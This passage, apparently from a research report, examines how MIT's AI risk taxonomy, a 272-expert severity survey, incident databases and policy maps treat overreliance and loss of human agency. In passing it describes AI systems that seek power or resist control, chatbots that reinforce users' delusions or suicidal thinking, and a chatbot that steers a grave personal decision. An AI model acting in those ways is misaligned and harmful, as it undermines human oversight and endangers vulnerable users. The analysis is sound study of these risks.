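These limitations affect the paper's practical advice. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards, but half of the risks under loss of agency belong to neither group. They also suggest that organisations concerned about safety during development might look at the risks that occur before deployment. Those risks include nothing about overreliance or loss of agency, even though developers decide how human a chatbot sounds long before anyone uses it. The timing code records when people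 suffer the harm, which may be years after the decision that made it likely.

### Where four claims ended up

Following individual claims into the database shows how the categories work in practice.

Before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the British government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, which warned that humans might increasingly hand over control to misaligned AI systems. It argued that people already do so, often because the systems are cheaper than human decision-makers or at least as effective. The paper listed this risk under "loss of control". MIT's coders put it under loss of human agency and attributed it to human decisions with unintended results, according to PromptRiskDB's *Humans might increasingly hand over control to misaligned AI systems*, a third-party copy of the record.

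This is a claim about passive loss of control. MIT's coders could have chosen 7.1, the subdomain for AI systems that act in conflict with human goals, because the government specified that the systems were misaligned. By choosing 5.2, they gave people's behavior priority over the systems' misalignment.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's hazards are spread across six of MIT's subdomains. Only one, loss of human agency, belongs to human-computer interaction, and enfeeblement fits most naturally there. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the database, the single entry from their paper in this subdomain is labelled "intentional", while the British warning about handing over control is labelled "unintentional". Yet both concern people who delegate because it is cheaper or more effective. The labels may differ because coders considered different parts of the process. Organisations delegate deliberately, but they don't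 intend to lose their competence.

Critch and Russell have no entries under human-computer interaction. MIT placed their risks in four other subdomains: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They claim that AI companies may create addictive products. The supplement to *The AI risk repository* mentions this under lack of capability or robustness, alongside laboratory leaks, as a harm that can follow when developers fail to build in adequate safeguards.

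Addiction is a form of dependence, so the claim would also fit MIT's definition of overreliance. But Critch and Russell focus on accountability, and so emphasize the maker's failure more than the user's condition. A reader who searches only under human-computer interaction would miss one of the few claims that connect harmful dependence on a product to the company that designed it.

The last claim is that individual users may get into the habit of accepting an AI system's suggestions, trust it without good reason, and ask its advice on matters outside its expertise. Those who lack confidence or are in emotional distress may be especially prone to "overtrust". This is almost exactly the standard meaning of overreliance, but MIT's coders filed it under loss of human agency, as with PromptRiskDB's *Overreliance on AI system undermining user autonomy*. They filed a similar claim, PromptRiskDB's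 *Overreliance*, under overreliance. It describes users who trust a language model too much, fail to check its answers, or act on them against their own knowledge.

The records differ mainly in emphasis. One describes the harm as lost autonomy, and the other as mistakes that follow from excessive trust. Since MIT's definition of overreliance mentions compromised autonomy, a coder could reasonably place either record in either category.

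### What a shared label leaves out

As a result, the same subdomain covers both a distressed person trusting a chatbot too much and humanity losing the ability to govern itself. These risks differ in ways that matter for judging severity. For example, a friend, a doctor or a better product might help the individual within weeks, whereas a whole society might have no such help.

The remedies differ too. A clearer warning about a chatbot's limits could reduce overtrust. It would do little for organisations that have to replace human decision-makers to keep up with competitors, and it might do nothing if the systems were so reliable that the warning was rarely needed.

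The database counts each claim as one risk. Neither of MIT's schemes has a field for how many people a harm affects or whether they can recover, so a user cannot filter for civilization-scale risks. That information is still available through the source quotations and page numbers linked to each entry. But the finding that a third of frameworks mention loss of human agency does not show how many of them describe a loss across a whole society.

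The division between the subdomains preserves some of the difference in scale. Hendrycks and Mazeika, the British government and Chin appear under loss of agency but not under overreliance. DeepMind's taxonomies and a report on public chatbots by the research organisation MITRE appear only under overreliance. MIT also seems to have separated Chin's two kinds of loss of control. Chin's paper has entries under both 5.2 and 7.1, which would fit gradual loss of control in 5.2 and sudden loss of control in 7.1. Loss of human agency is therefore the better place to start looking for claims about enfeeblement, but a reader would have to separate them by hand from claims about individual users.

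### Why related claims appear in other domains

MIT's coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, even though Slattery and colleagues say many risks span several. As a result, risks closely related to overreliance and loss of agency end up in different subdomains.

Some claims fall under the socioeconomic harms in domain 6. Declining employment quality (6.2) includes claims that AI takes over the complex parts of a job and leaves workers with monotonous tasks. Devaluation of human effort (6.3) includes claims that people come to value human skills less because machines can produce similar work. The latter category is close to Stuart Russell's worry about the decay of learning, although MIT's definition focuses on creative work and the economy.

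MIT defines competitive dynamics (6.4) as a race between AI developers or "state-like actors", so the subdomain does not cover, for example, a hospital that delegates decisions to AI to keep up with a neighbouring hospital. That case fits the longer description of loss of agency better, as long as the coder treats delegation as the harm and competition as background.

Other claims go to domain 7, on the safety and limitations of AI systems. Systems that seek power or resist control belong under 7.1, so active and passive loss of control can end up in different domains. Poor reliability belongs under 7.3, so MIT also puts excessive trust and inadequate performance in different domains, although overreliance involves both. Systems whose decisions people cannot understand belong under 7.4, even though this opacity also makes it harder for people to notice when they should stop relying on a system.

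One form of overreliance appears under malicious use. The supplement's description of fraud and scams (4.3) includes possible harm to the intellectual development of students who regularly rely on AI for schoolwork. A student who cheats may well intend to deceive a teacher, but the lost learning is a form of deskilling, or a failure to acquire the skills in the first place.

The totals for human-computer interaction therefore understate how often frameworks raise these concerns. More importantly, the rule breaks up causal chains. Suppose competition leads firms to automate, their staff lose skills, and poor oversight then allows an unreliable system to cause a disaster. A source that lists these as separate risks could contribute entries to domains 5, 6 and 7, with nothing to indicate that one leads to another. Slattery and colleagues state that the database does not capture interactions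 between risks.

The choice of a single category also depends heavily on the coder. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. The claims about overtrust suggest that the boundary between overreliance and loss of agency would be a good place to start such a test.

### The case for MIT's design

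Slattery and colleagues argue for a common scheme, saying that writers on AI risk use the same words for different problems and different words for the same problem. Psychologists call these mistakes "jingle-jangle fallacies". Without shared categories, companies, auditors and governments may overlook risks or misunderstand each other.

Broad categories make the repository easier to use as a checklist. A company that works through all 24 subdomains will at least have to consider overreliance and loss of agency, which many frameworks omit. The average framework covers only about eight of the subdomains. Narrower categories might describe each harm more accurately, but they would make the list longer. The team had already tried a more detailed version of the causal scheme and cut each question to three answers, because two covered most clearly described risks and the third could cover everything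 else.

They also had a reason not to add judgements about scale, since their coders tried to follow each source's wording and avoid inferring what its writers meant. If a source warns that "humans" may lose autonomy without saying how many, a coder who labelled the risk civilization-scale would be adding something the source didn't say. A scale field with an "unspecified" option, like the one in the existing causal questions, could have avoided this problem, but coders would then have had to answer a fourth question about every risk.

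Slattery and colleagues accept that their design gives up some precision to be comprehensive. This is reasonable for a catalogue whose users can open each entry and read the original claim. It is harder to justify when people treat a subdomain as a single risk, because "loss of human agency" then becomes one name for several different harms, an example of the problem the team set out to solve. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in MIT's incident data, where each incident has only one domain label even though many incidents span several domains.

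One expert who reviewed an early version of the causal scheme suggested recording severity and probability, which the team left for future work. Researchers from MIT and Queensland have since asked 272 experts to assess all 24 subdomains for both, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

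## How 272 experts rated the severity of the two MIT categories

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how much harm each of MIT's 24 risk categories could do between late 2025 and late 2030. Overreliance ranked 20th by expected severity but eighth when the experts picked the risks that concerned them most.

### Three rounds of ratings

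Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and written reasons help to separate real disagreement from misread definitions. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts received charts of the previous round's ratings, along with anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. The forms were prefilled with each expert's earlier answers, which stood unless the expert changed them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

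To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to work on AI governance and risk. They then declared which of the 24 risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. Overreliance had 111 raters and loss of human agency had 127. Across all the risks, the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

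The average expert claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 areas, so "expertise" is a fairly loose term in this study. An expert on overreliance is someone who works on AI risk and reports knowing about overreliance. They might have studied automation bias in pilots for twenty years or only read a few papers about chatbots.

### How 100 points become a severity score

For each risk they knew, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

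The scale describes each level in ten areas of harm. Three of them look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to limited restrictions |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands |
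| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Complete abolition of rights, or a global human rights catastrophe |

The other seven areas are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, democratic norms and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study.

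To compute a mean severity, one multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert gives 5 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 10 to catastrophic:

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.35) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.10) = 3.2

A second expert, also invented, puts 80 points on substantial harm and 20 on severe. The mean is again 3.2, although this expert sees no chance of a catastrophe. If we use the lowest loss in each level and count negligible harm as zero, the first expert expects a loss of about $10 billion and the second about $21 million. The mean doesn't reflect this gap because each step up the scale adds one point, even where the losses grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Saeri and colleagues therefore report the probability of catastrophe alongside the mean.

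### Results for overreliance and loss of human agency

Under business as usual, three risks tied for the highest mean severity at 3.49: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. Saeri and colleagues tabulate exact values only for these five and chart the rest, which also appear in MIT's interactive *AI Priority Risk View*. Neither overreliance nor loss of agency made the top five, so neither has a mean above 3.44. Median scores across the 24 risks cluster around "substantial", so risks with different ranks often have similar scores, and overreliance's 20th place doesn't mean that experts considered it harmless.

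With pragmatic mitigations, the mean severity rating of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, to 3.08 or less for both categories. Both would then have an estimated 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe. Five other risks stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment as well as environmental harm, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

Under business as usual, the experts gave false information an average 12.8% chance of causing catastrophe, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. The intervals for the top five risks are all between 9 and 13 percentage points wide, so a difference of two or three points between risks means little. Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping: they repeatedly redrew the panel at random from its own members and recalculated the average. The intervals show how much the average might shift with a different set of similar experts, but they don't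 measure whether those experts are right.

The effect of mitigations is even harder to interpret, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario brief, so experts may have imagined different policies. One expert on overreliance objected to the words "cost-effective", arguing that nobody economises on safety in nuclear power. Another noticed that ratings for overreliance shifted by about five percentage points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of that came from people's tendency to choose round numbers.

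The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors are to each risk. For overreliance, health care received a median rating of 4 out of 5, or "highly vulnerable". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, attributes this to the immediate human cost when medical AI fails. That explanation applies more to doctors who accept wrong answers than to doctors who lose a skill, since the latter's patients may come to no harm while the system works. Across all 24 risks, experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

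Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability partly by exposure, meaning how much people and operations interact with AI systems or depend on them. Dependence on AI exposes people to most other risks, but with overreliance it is already most of the harm, so a sector that depends heavily on AI would be rated vulnerable almost by definition.

### Why concern and severity disagree

Part of the gap between eighth and 20th place comes from turning scores into ranks. Each expert could name up to three top concerns. Only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, which came first, and 21.6% named the risk in fifth place, so at most 21.6% named overreliance, in eighth. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. A modest change in either set of answers could move overreliance several places, but a gap of twelve places is probably too large to be noise alone.

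The two rankings also come from different groups. All 272 experts could name overreliance as a concern, but only the 111 who said they knew about it rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that concern may partly reflect the salience of risks outside a respondent's own field. Specialists may be less impressed by vivid stories about people attached to chatbots. The study's data are public, so somebody could test this explanation by comparing how often the 111 and the other experts named overreliance as a top concern. It would fail if the specialists named it just as often.

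Counting votes and averaging scores can also produce different rankings from the same opinions. If a fifth of experts rate a risk at 5 and the rest rate it at 2.5, its mean is 3.0, but it could still collect votes from 20% of the panel. A risk that everyone rates at 3.3 has a higher mean but might be nobody's top concern. If opinion about overreliance is divided in this way, that is enough to explain why the two methods rank it differently.

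An expert can reasonably be most concerned about a harm that is already happening, even if other harms would be more extreme. One expert who rated the severity of overreliance found negligible or minor harm hard to imagine because lawyers had already filed court briefs with citations invented by AI, which could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. But a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, and no worse, scores exactly 3.0, while the top five risks all gain from the points that experts placed on severe and catastrophic outcomes.

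The severity scale itself is a more troubling explanation, because none of its ten areas covers skill, cognition or autonomy. Saeri and colleagues say its intangible harms include effects on wellbeing, but none of the areas has that name either. If a population could no longer think through a problem unaided, the scale would count only consequences such as deaths, financial losses or restricted rights, and not the dependence itself.

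Saeri and colleagues recognised this kind of problem for another risk, the welfare of AI systems, which also had no column. They told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, learned from comments that this was difficult, and left the ratings out of the main charts. They report no such instruction for lost skills, and they kept overreliance in the charts. However, when discussing the two ranks for overreliance, they say that concern may include things the severity scale "does not fully capture".

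A missing column can't fully explain the result, though, because competitive dynamics has no column either and it tied for first. Experts evidently had little trouble imagining how a race between AI developers could lead to deaths or huge losses within a few years.

Nor can slowness alone explain the low rank. Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because a shorter one would tie experts too closely to current systems and a longer one would add a great deal of uncertainty. That is reasonable for cyberattacks. For deskilling it cuts the story off near the beginning, since many of today's professionals will still remember in 2030 how they worked before they had AI. Yet environmental damage is often slow too, and environmental harm kept a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. It has a column of its own, in which the levels distinguish reversible from irreversible damage. (It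 also had the smallest panel, so the figure is shakier than most.)

The gradual forms of overreliance have no column of their own, and they lead to the harms that do only through many steps. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social and economic shifts, and that this could have systematically affected the ratings. The comparisons with competitive dynamics and environmental harm suggest that the ranking is a poor guide to the long-term severity of dependence, though they don't prove it, since both risks differ from overreliance in many other ways. The ranking is better evidence that experts consider overreliance less likely than most AI risks to cause mass deaths or enormous losses by 2030.

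Some experts may also have been confused about what "overreliance" meant. One who named it as a top concern described societies gradually handing decisions to AI, and an erosion of judgement that "evolves silently" and becomes extremely difficult to reverse. This is much closer to enfeeblement than to a lawyer filing a bad brief, and under MIT's definitions it arguably belongs to loss of human agency. Saeri and colleagues chose the comments they published partly because each reflected a pattern among several experts. If many experts were thinking of this larger harm when they named their concerns, and of small daily errors when they rated severity, the two ranks measure different things.

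### Ten points for lock-in

In the published comments on loss of human agency, experts used the same scale in quite different ways. One expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment and "value lock-in", in which later generations cannot change their society's values. This is the clearest example in the comments of an expert treating loss of agency as a civilization-scale risk.

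The expert's reasoning is not entirely consistent. In the same comment, they say that cheap, practical controls seldom address these failures, yet they halve the probability when such controls are in place. They also hold users primarily responsible and want mitigations to rely on people's AI literacy and critical thinking. This makes sense for the everyday harms they mention, such as losses of more than $10,000 from careless delegation. But it is hard to see how a careful user could prevent lock-in, which would happen to a whole society whether or not that user delegated anything.

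A second expert gave a 10% chance of severe harm, one level below catastrophe, based on the physical harm column. They pointed to suicides linked to daily use of AI as a companion or therapist, and feared that more would follow, particularly among young people. They also mentioned workers who might lose their sense of purpose. The comment begins with the word "overreliance", although it appears under loss of agency. MIT's coders also had trouble separating these two categories, and the same problem affects the severity ratings. A 10% rating can refer to deaths among isolated users or to a society that can no longer change course, so an average of these ratings has no single meaning.

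Others worried about how loss of agency might combine with other risks. One imagined people delegating so much to tools owned by two companies that their critical thinking declined while the owners' influence grew. Another expected millions of autonomous AI agents to form a system that people could not follow but depended on too heavily to switch off. The experts could not score such combinations because the questionnaire used a separate 100 points for each risk. A survey that divides such a scenario among power centralization, multi-agent risks and loss of agency could underrate its overall severity.

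The expert who wrote about AI agents was also concerned because they expected people to neglect loss of agency over the next five years, even though those years might offer the only real chance of avoiding the worst outcomes. Someone who holds this view could name loss of agency as a top concern and still give it a low severity score for 2030, because they expect the harm to come later.

Experts also disagreed about who should deal with these risks. Across nearly all 24 risks, the panel gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility of 4 or 5 out of 5, and users no more than a moderate share. Unlike the expert who blamed users, another raised developers to "primarily responsible" for loss of agency, because developers' design choices determine how much autonomy people keep. A third, commenting on overreliance, put the responsibility on firms that buy AI systems, which may have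 reasons to ignore effective safeguards. Saeri and colleagues consider such disagreements largely normative and think more data would not settle them.

### Why every risk came out above 5%

The experts' estimate of a more than 5% chance that loss of human agency will cause a catastrophe by 2030, even after reasonable precautions, is an average of subjective probabilities. A minority of high estimates can raise such an average substantially. If 80 experts out of 100 say 1% and the other 20 say 25%, the mean is 5.8%, although the typical expert thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found that experts' severity ratings differed most in the tails, especially in how much probability they gave to catastrophic outcomes.

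It is also suspicious that none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. One of them is AI welfare, for which the scale had no suitable column, and some experts said their ratings of it reflected confusion about the question. Since even that risk reached 5%, the format may partly explain why none fell lower. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may feel they should put a few in each. Some experts didn't, including one on disinformation who gave two of the boxes 0.1% each, but it wouldn't take many others to raise an average from 2% to 5%.

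The panel's makeup probably raised the severity ratings too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated only the areas they knew, where their worries might be greatest. Of the 826 people invited through channels the team could track, 163 took part. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. Of the panel, 79% came from Europe or North America and 68% were men.

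Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a margin wide enough to count 7% and 0.7% as consistent. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one of them set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths, compared with 1 million in this study.

The 24 probabilities also can't be meaningfully added together, because the same disaster could count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one would occur. They treat 10% as a convenient reference point and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. MIT's summary makes a stronger claim, that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. Both human-computer interaction categories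 fall below 10% in the scenario with mitigations, but for the reasons above, this is not evidence that they are tolerable.

Finally, "catastrophic" on this scale covers a wide range. A loss of $100 billion over five years qualifies, or $20 billion a year worldwide. Several experts pointed out that scams or cyberattacks already cost more than that. Overreliance could cause a loss that large if enough firms acted on enough wrong answers, but the firms could recover by checking their work. An irreversible loss of humanity's ability to govern itself would receive the same 5 points. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million at which the top level begins. A 5–10% chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency covers this whole range, so the chance of enfeeblement could be far lower.

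## How often the harm appears in incident and policy records

MIT researchers sort reported AI incidents into the same 24 categories that Saeri and colleagues used when they asked experts what AI might do by 2030. Overreliance and loss of human agency rarely appear. In June 2026, the human-computer interaction domain, which contains both, had 42 of 1,498 incidents (2.8%). But researchers who searched the same database specifically for overreliance found it in 11% of incidents.

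### How the Tracker labels an incident

The reports come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news coverage of AI mishaps. Members of the public and experts submit reports, and editors combine those about the same event into one incident. MIT's AI Incident Tracker then uses a language model to classify each incident. It now covers 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

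*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a model classifies incidents in two steps. The model first summarises the reports, lists the harms and chooses a domain, a subdomain and a cause. It then rates the severity of each harm using only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The model also writes a short justification for every choice so that people can trace its mistakes.

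The count for overreliance is probably too low because the Tracker assigns each incident to only one subdomain. For example, when a lawyer files a brief with citations invented by a chatbot, the MIT taxonomy has one subdomain for the chatbot's false information and another for the lawyer's failure to check it, but the Tracker counts the case under only one of them.

*The AI Risk Repository*'s categories were also designed for risks, and MIT's researchers later applied them to incidents, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. People writing about risks can discuss overreliance in general, while a reporter usually starts with what went wrong.

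### 42 incidents or 147

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the number of incidents in each domain as of 10 June 2026:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 37.9% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21.0% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16.2% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13.1% |
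| Privacy and security | 112 | 7.5% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 2.8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 1.6% |

They do not divide the 42 incidents between overreliance and loss of agency, though the Tracker's interactive chart can show incidents by subdomain. Together the two categories make up about 7% of the risks in MIT's repository, more than twice their share of reported incidents.

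Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in this domain rose in 2025, while those involving misinformation and discrimination fell. The domain includes cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", in which conversations with a chatbot appear to reinforce a user's delusions.

A recent lawsuit concerns the kind of event that fits MIT's definition of overreliance, which includes turning to AI in an emergency. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death and failed to intervene when he said he intended to die. But the case also fits "exposure to toxic content", which includes harmful advice, and the Tracker's model must classify it as one or the other.

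Loss of human agency is harder to illustrate with a single event. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) mentions a chatbot that convinced its user to have a dog put down. The available reports did not establish whether this was the wrong choice. If it was the right one, the only harm is that a machine steered a grave personal decision, and journalists may not report that as harm.

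Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, avoided the problem of competing categories by asking only whether each incident involved overreliance. They gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The instructions were to include cases in which people failed to check an AI system's output or to step in when they should have, and to exclude scams and other cases in which AI deceived somebody. They counted an incident only if all three models classified it as overreliance, which left 147 incidents.

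To check these labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The researcher disagreed with about 30% of the models' overreliance labels. These figures need some caution, because the paper describes a sample with 50 incidents labelled as overreliance but reports results for only 37. If 30% of the 147 labels were wrong, about 103 incidents would remain, or nearly 8%. That is still well over twice the combined share of overreliance and loss of agency in the Tracker.

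Most of the difference probably arises because the Tracker counts overreliance only when it is the best single description of an incident, while Ibrahim and colleagues counted it wherever it played a part. Other researchers allow several labels per incident. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a method that has a model classify each incident three times and keeps every category that comes up at least twice. MIT is considering a similar method, in which a model would score how relevant each category is.

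### What the Tracker can say about severity

The June 2026 data include ratings of every incident on the same ten types of harm as the expert survey, none of which covers lost skill or autonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now also includes psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Epistemic harm, which concerns people's knowledge and how they form beliefs, might capture some of what happens when users stop thinking for themselves. However, each rating still covers a single incident, and the MIT team says the scale misses diffuse harms that build up over many events.

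Giudici and colleagues analyse severity by type of harm across all seven domains combined, so they give no separate figure for overreliance or loss of agency. Users of the Tracker can filter incidents by severity and subdomain, but an average from so few incidents would be unreliable because human reviewers disagree about the ratings. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, only one of which was chosen to represent human-computer interaction. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models matched or beat this low score when compared with the reviewers' final consensus.

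The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, so the counts may change too.

### Why autonomy harms top another count

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reached a seemingly opposite result. In the 499 generative AI incidents they studied, harms to autonomy were the most common category. Their list of harms combined DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy with one by Abercrombie and colleagues, which supplied the autonomy category.

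The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Two researchers practised on a tenth of them, coded the rest separately, and met to settle their disagreements. They assigned each incident up to two harm labels and every cause, or "failure mode", that applied. When a report did not show whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed the worst case.

In all but one case, the autonomy harm fell on people or organisations other than the system's user, so the result is not good evidence that people are losing control of their lives to AI. Most of the malicious-use cases were impersonations, such as fraudsters imitating a company executive's voice. These victims never relied on the AI system, and many did not know anyone was using it.

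The paper's chart shows each category's frequency by depth of colour and gives no percentage for autonomy. The failure mode that Li and colleagues call "improper use" is a better guide to overreliance. It covers people who use generative AI for work that requires professional training or must meet industry standards, and fail to review the output properly. Li and colleagues found it in 23 incidents, or 4.6%, compared with 198 for malicious use. In this scheme, overreliance is mainly a cause of other harms, such as false evidence in court.

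The pattern may be specific to generative AI. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Autonomy harms were also the most common in that study, but the victims were mostly the people interacting with the system.

### Why gradual losses rarely become incidents

These databases generally include a harm only if it has a date, a victim and someone to report it. When a driver follows a satellite navigation system the wrong way up a motorway, the incident may have all three. If the same driver's sense of direction fades over ten years, the loss has no specific date, and the driver may not notice it or may think the convenience was worth it. When a whole country loses the skill, journalists have even less reason to single out one driver.

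Li and colleagues say that both of their sources define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. They name the loss of critical thinking as a harm measurable only over months or years, and they chose not to guess which incidents might be early signs of it. A broader definition would not necessarily capture this kind of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that some definitions include harm that has not yet occurred, but a driver who can't find the way without satellite navigation still has no event to report.

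People also have more reason to report some harms than others. Grieving parents may sue, and a company that loses money to someone posing as an executive may call the police. But as Li and colleagues point out, an employee who uses AI without permission has a reason to hide it, even if they are losing skill. Li and colleagues expect that many cumulative harms, including weaker critical thinking and psychological addiction, may fall largely on users. If so, their finding that most victims are people other than the user partly reflects what gets into the news.

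Such a record can be misleading about environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident in the Tracker has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Yet data centres use electricity and water every day, and people can measure that use without an incident. Giudici and colleagues rank environmental harm first on their concentration indices, mainly because its ratings are bunched at the lowest level. They warn that a high value does not mean greater severity.

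### Whether few incidents mean little harm

The simplest explanation for a low count is that the harm is rare or mild. This explanation deserves some weight because journalists readily cover lawyers who trust invented citations and users who become obsessed with chatbots, so a large number of deaths or ruined businesses caused by overreliance would be hard to miss. Ibrahim and colleagues found that overreliance incidents increased with the use of AI but remained a fairly steady share of all incidents over the past decade, which offers little support for the idea that overreliance is overtaking other AI harms.

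Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, warns that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Underreporting alone does not defeat this argument, because if every type of harm were equally underreported, their shares would still be informative. But reporting is probably uneven. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational harms such as deepfakes receive too much coverage, and gradual losses have almost no way of being recorded.

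A lack of reports is more reassuring when a widespread harm would be likely to produce them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a harm is widespread, and that no reports would appear if it were not. If the harm is sudden and would produce reports 95% of the time when widespread, finding none lowers the probability that it is widespread to about 5%. If the harm is slow and would produce reports only 10% of the time, finding none lowers the probability to about 47%.

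System failures offer a better test for deskilling. If people had already lost skills they badly needed, staff would be unable to cope when some AI systems went down, and such an event would have a date and victims. A long record of failures in which staff coped well would be good evidence that deskilling was not yet severe. But the Tracker's totals cannot provide that evidence, because its model could reasonably put an outage under "lack of capability or robustness", a category that would not show the lost skill. In an earlier classification of 988 incidents, the AI Incident Database listed 253 under that heading. Somebody would have to read those reports to judge whether the people involved could have managed without the system.

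### What the Governance Map counts

Laws and policies can address a slow harm before anyone has reported a victim. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) keeps AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents. MIT researchers used a language model to classify more than 1,000 of these documents for the April 2026 update of MIT's Governance Map, which CSET announced in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The model rated how well each document covered each of the 24 subdomains, so a single document could count under several.

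Overreliance and loss of human agency both rank in the middle of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's 24 subdomains by the number of documents that cover them. The Initiative lists the five most covered and five least covered subdomains, and neither harm is on either list, so each must rank between sixth and 19th. The exact counts are in an interactive chart.

The most widely covered subdomains are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and transparency. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, economic and cultural devaluation, power centralization, and environmental harm receive the least coverage. MIT researchers suggest that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is in policy debate and how easily it fits existing regulation. So a middling rank is weak evidence of how seriously governments take a harm.

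Another limit is that the ranks reflect what American lawmakers have proposed more than what governments around the world require. Most of the documents are American, and the archive is mostly English-language government proposals, the majority of them federal. A bill that never passes counts as much as a law in force unless the user filters it out.

The model's mistakes could also affect the results for the two harms. MIT's researchers found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when the document only contains language about governance. It might therefore count a general sentence about human oversight as coverage of loss of agency, even if the document required nobody to preserve people's ability to decide for themselves.

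## The International AI Safety Report: from passive loss of control to risks to human autonomy

The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write at governments' request, assesses how strong the evidence is for harms from AI. The January 2025 edition treated overreliance mainly as one way that people might lose control of AI. The February 2026 edition moved most of the subject to a new section called "Risks to human autonomy", where nearly all the evidence concerns individual users.

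### Who writes the report and how they sort risks

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending countries agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to produce it. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide a secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term host. The UN climate panel's reports inspired the project, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, Bengio's research institute.

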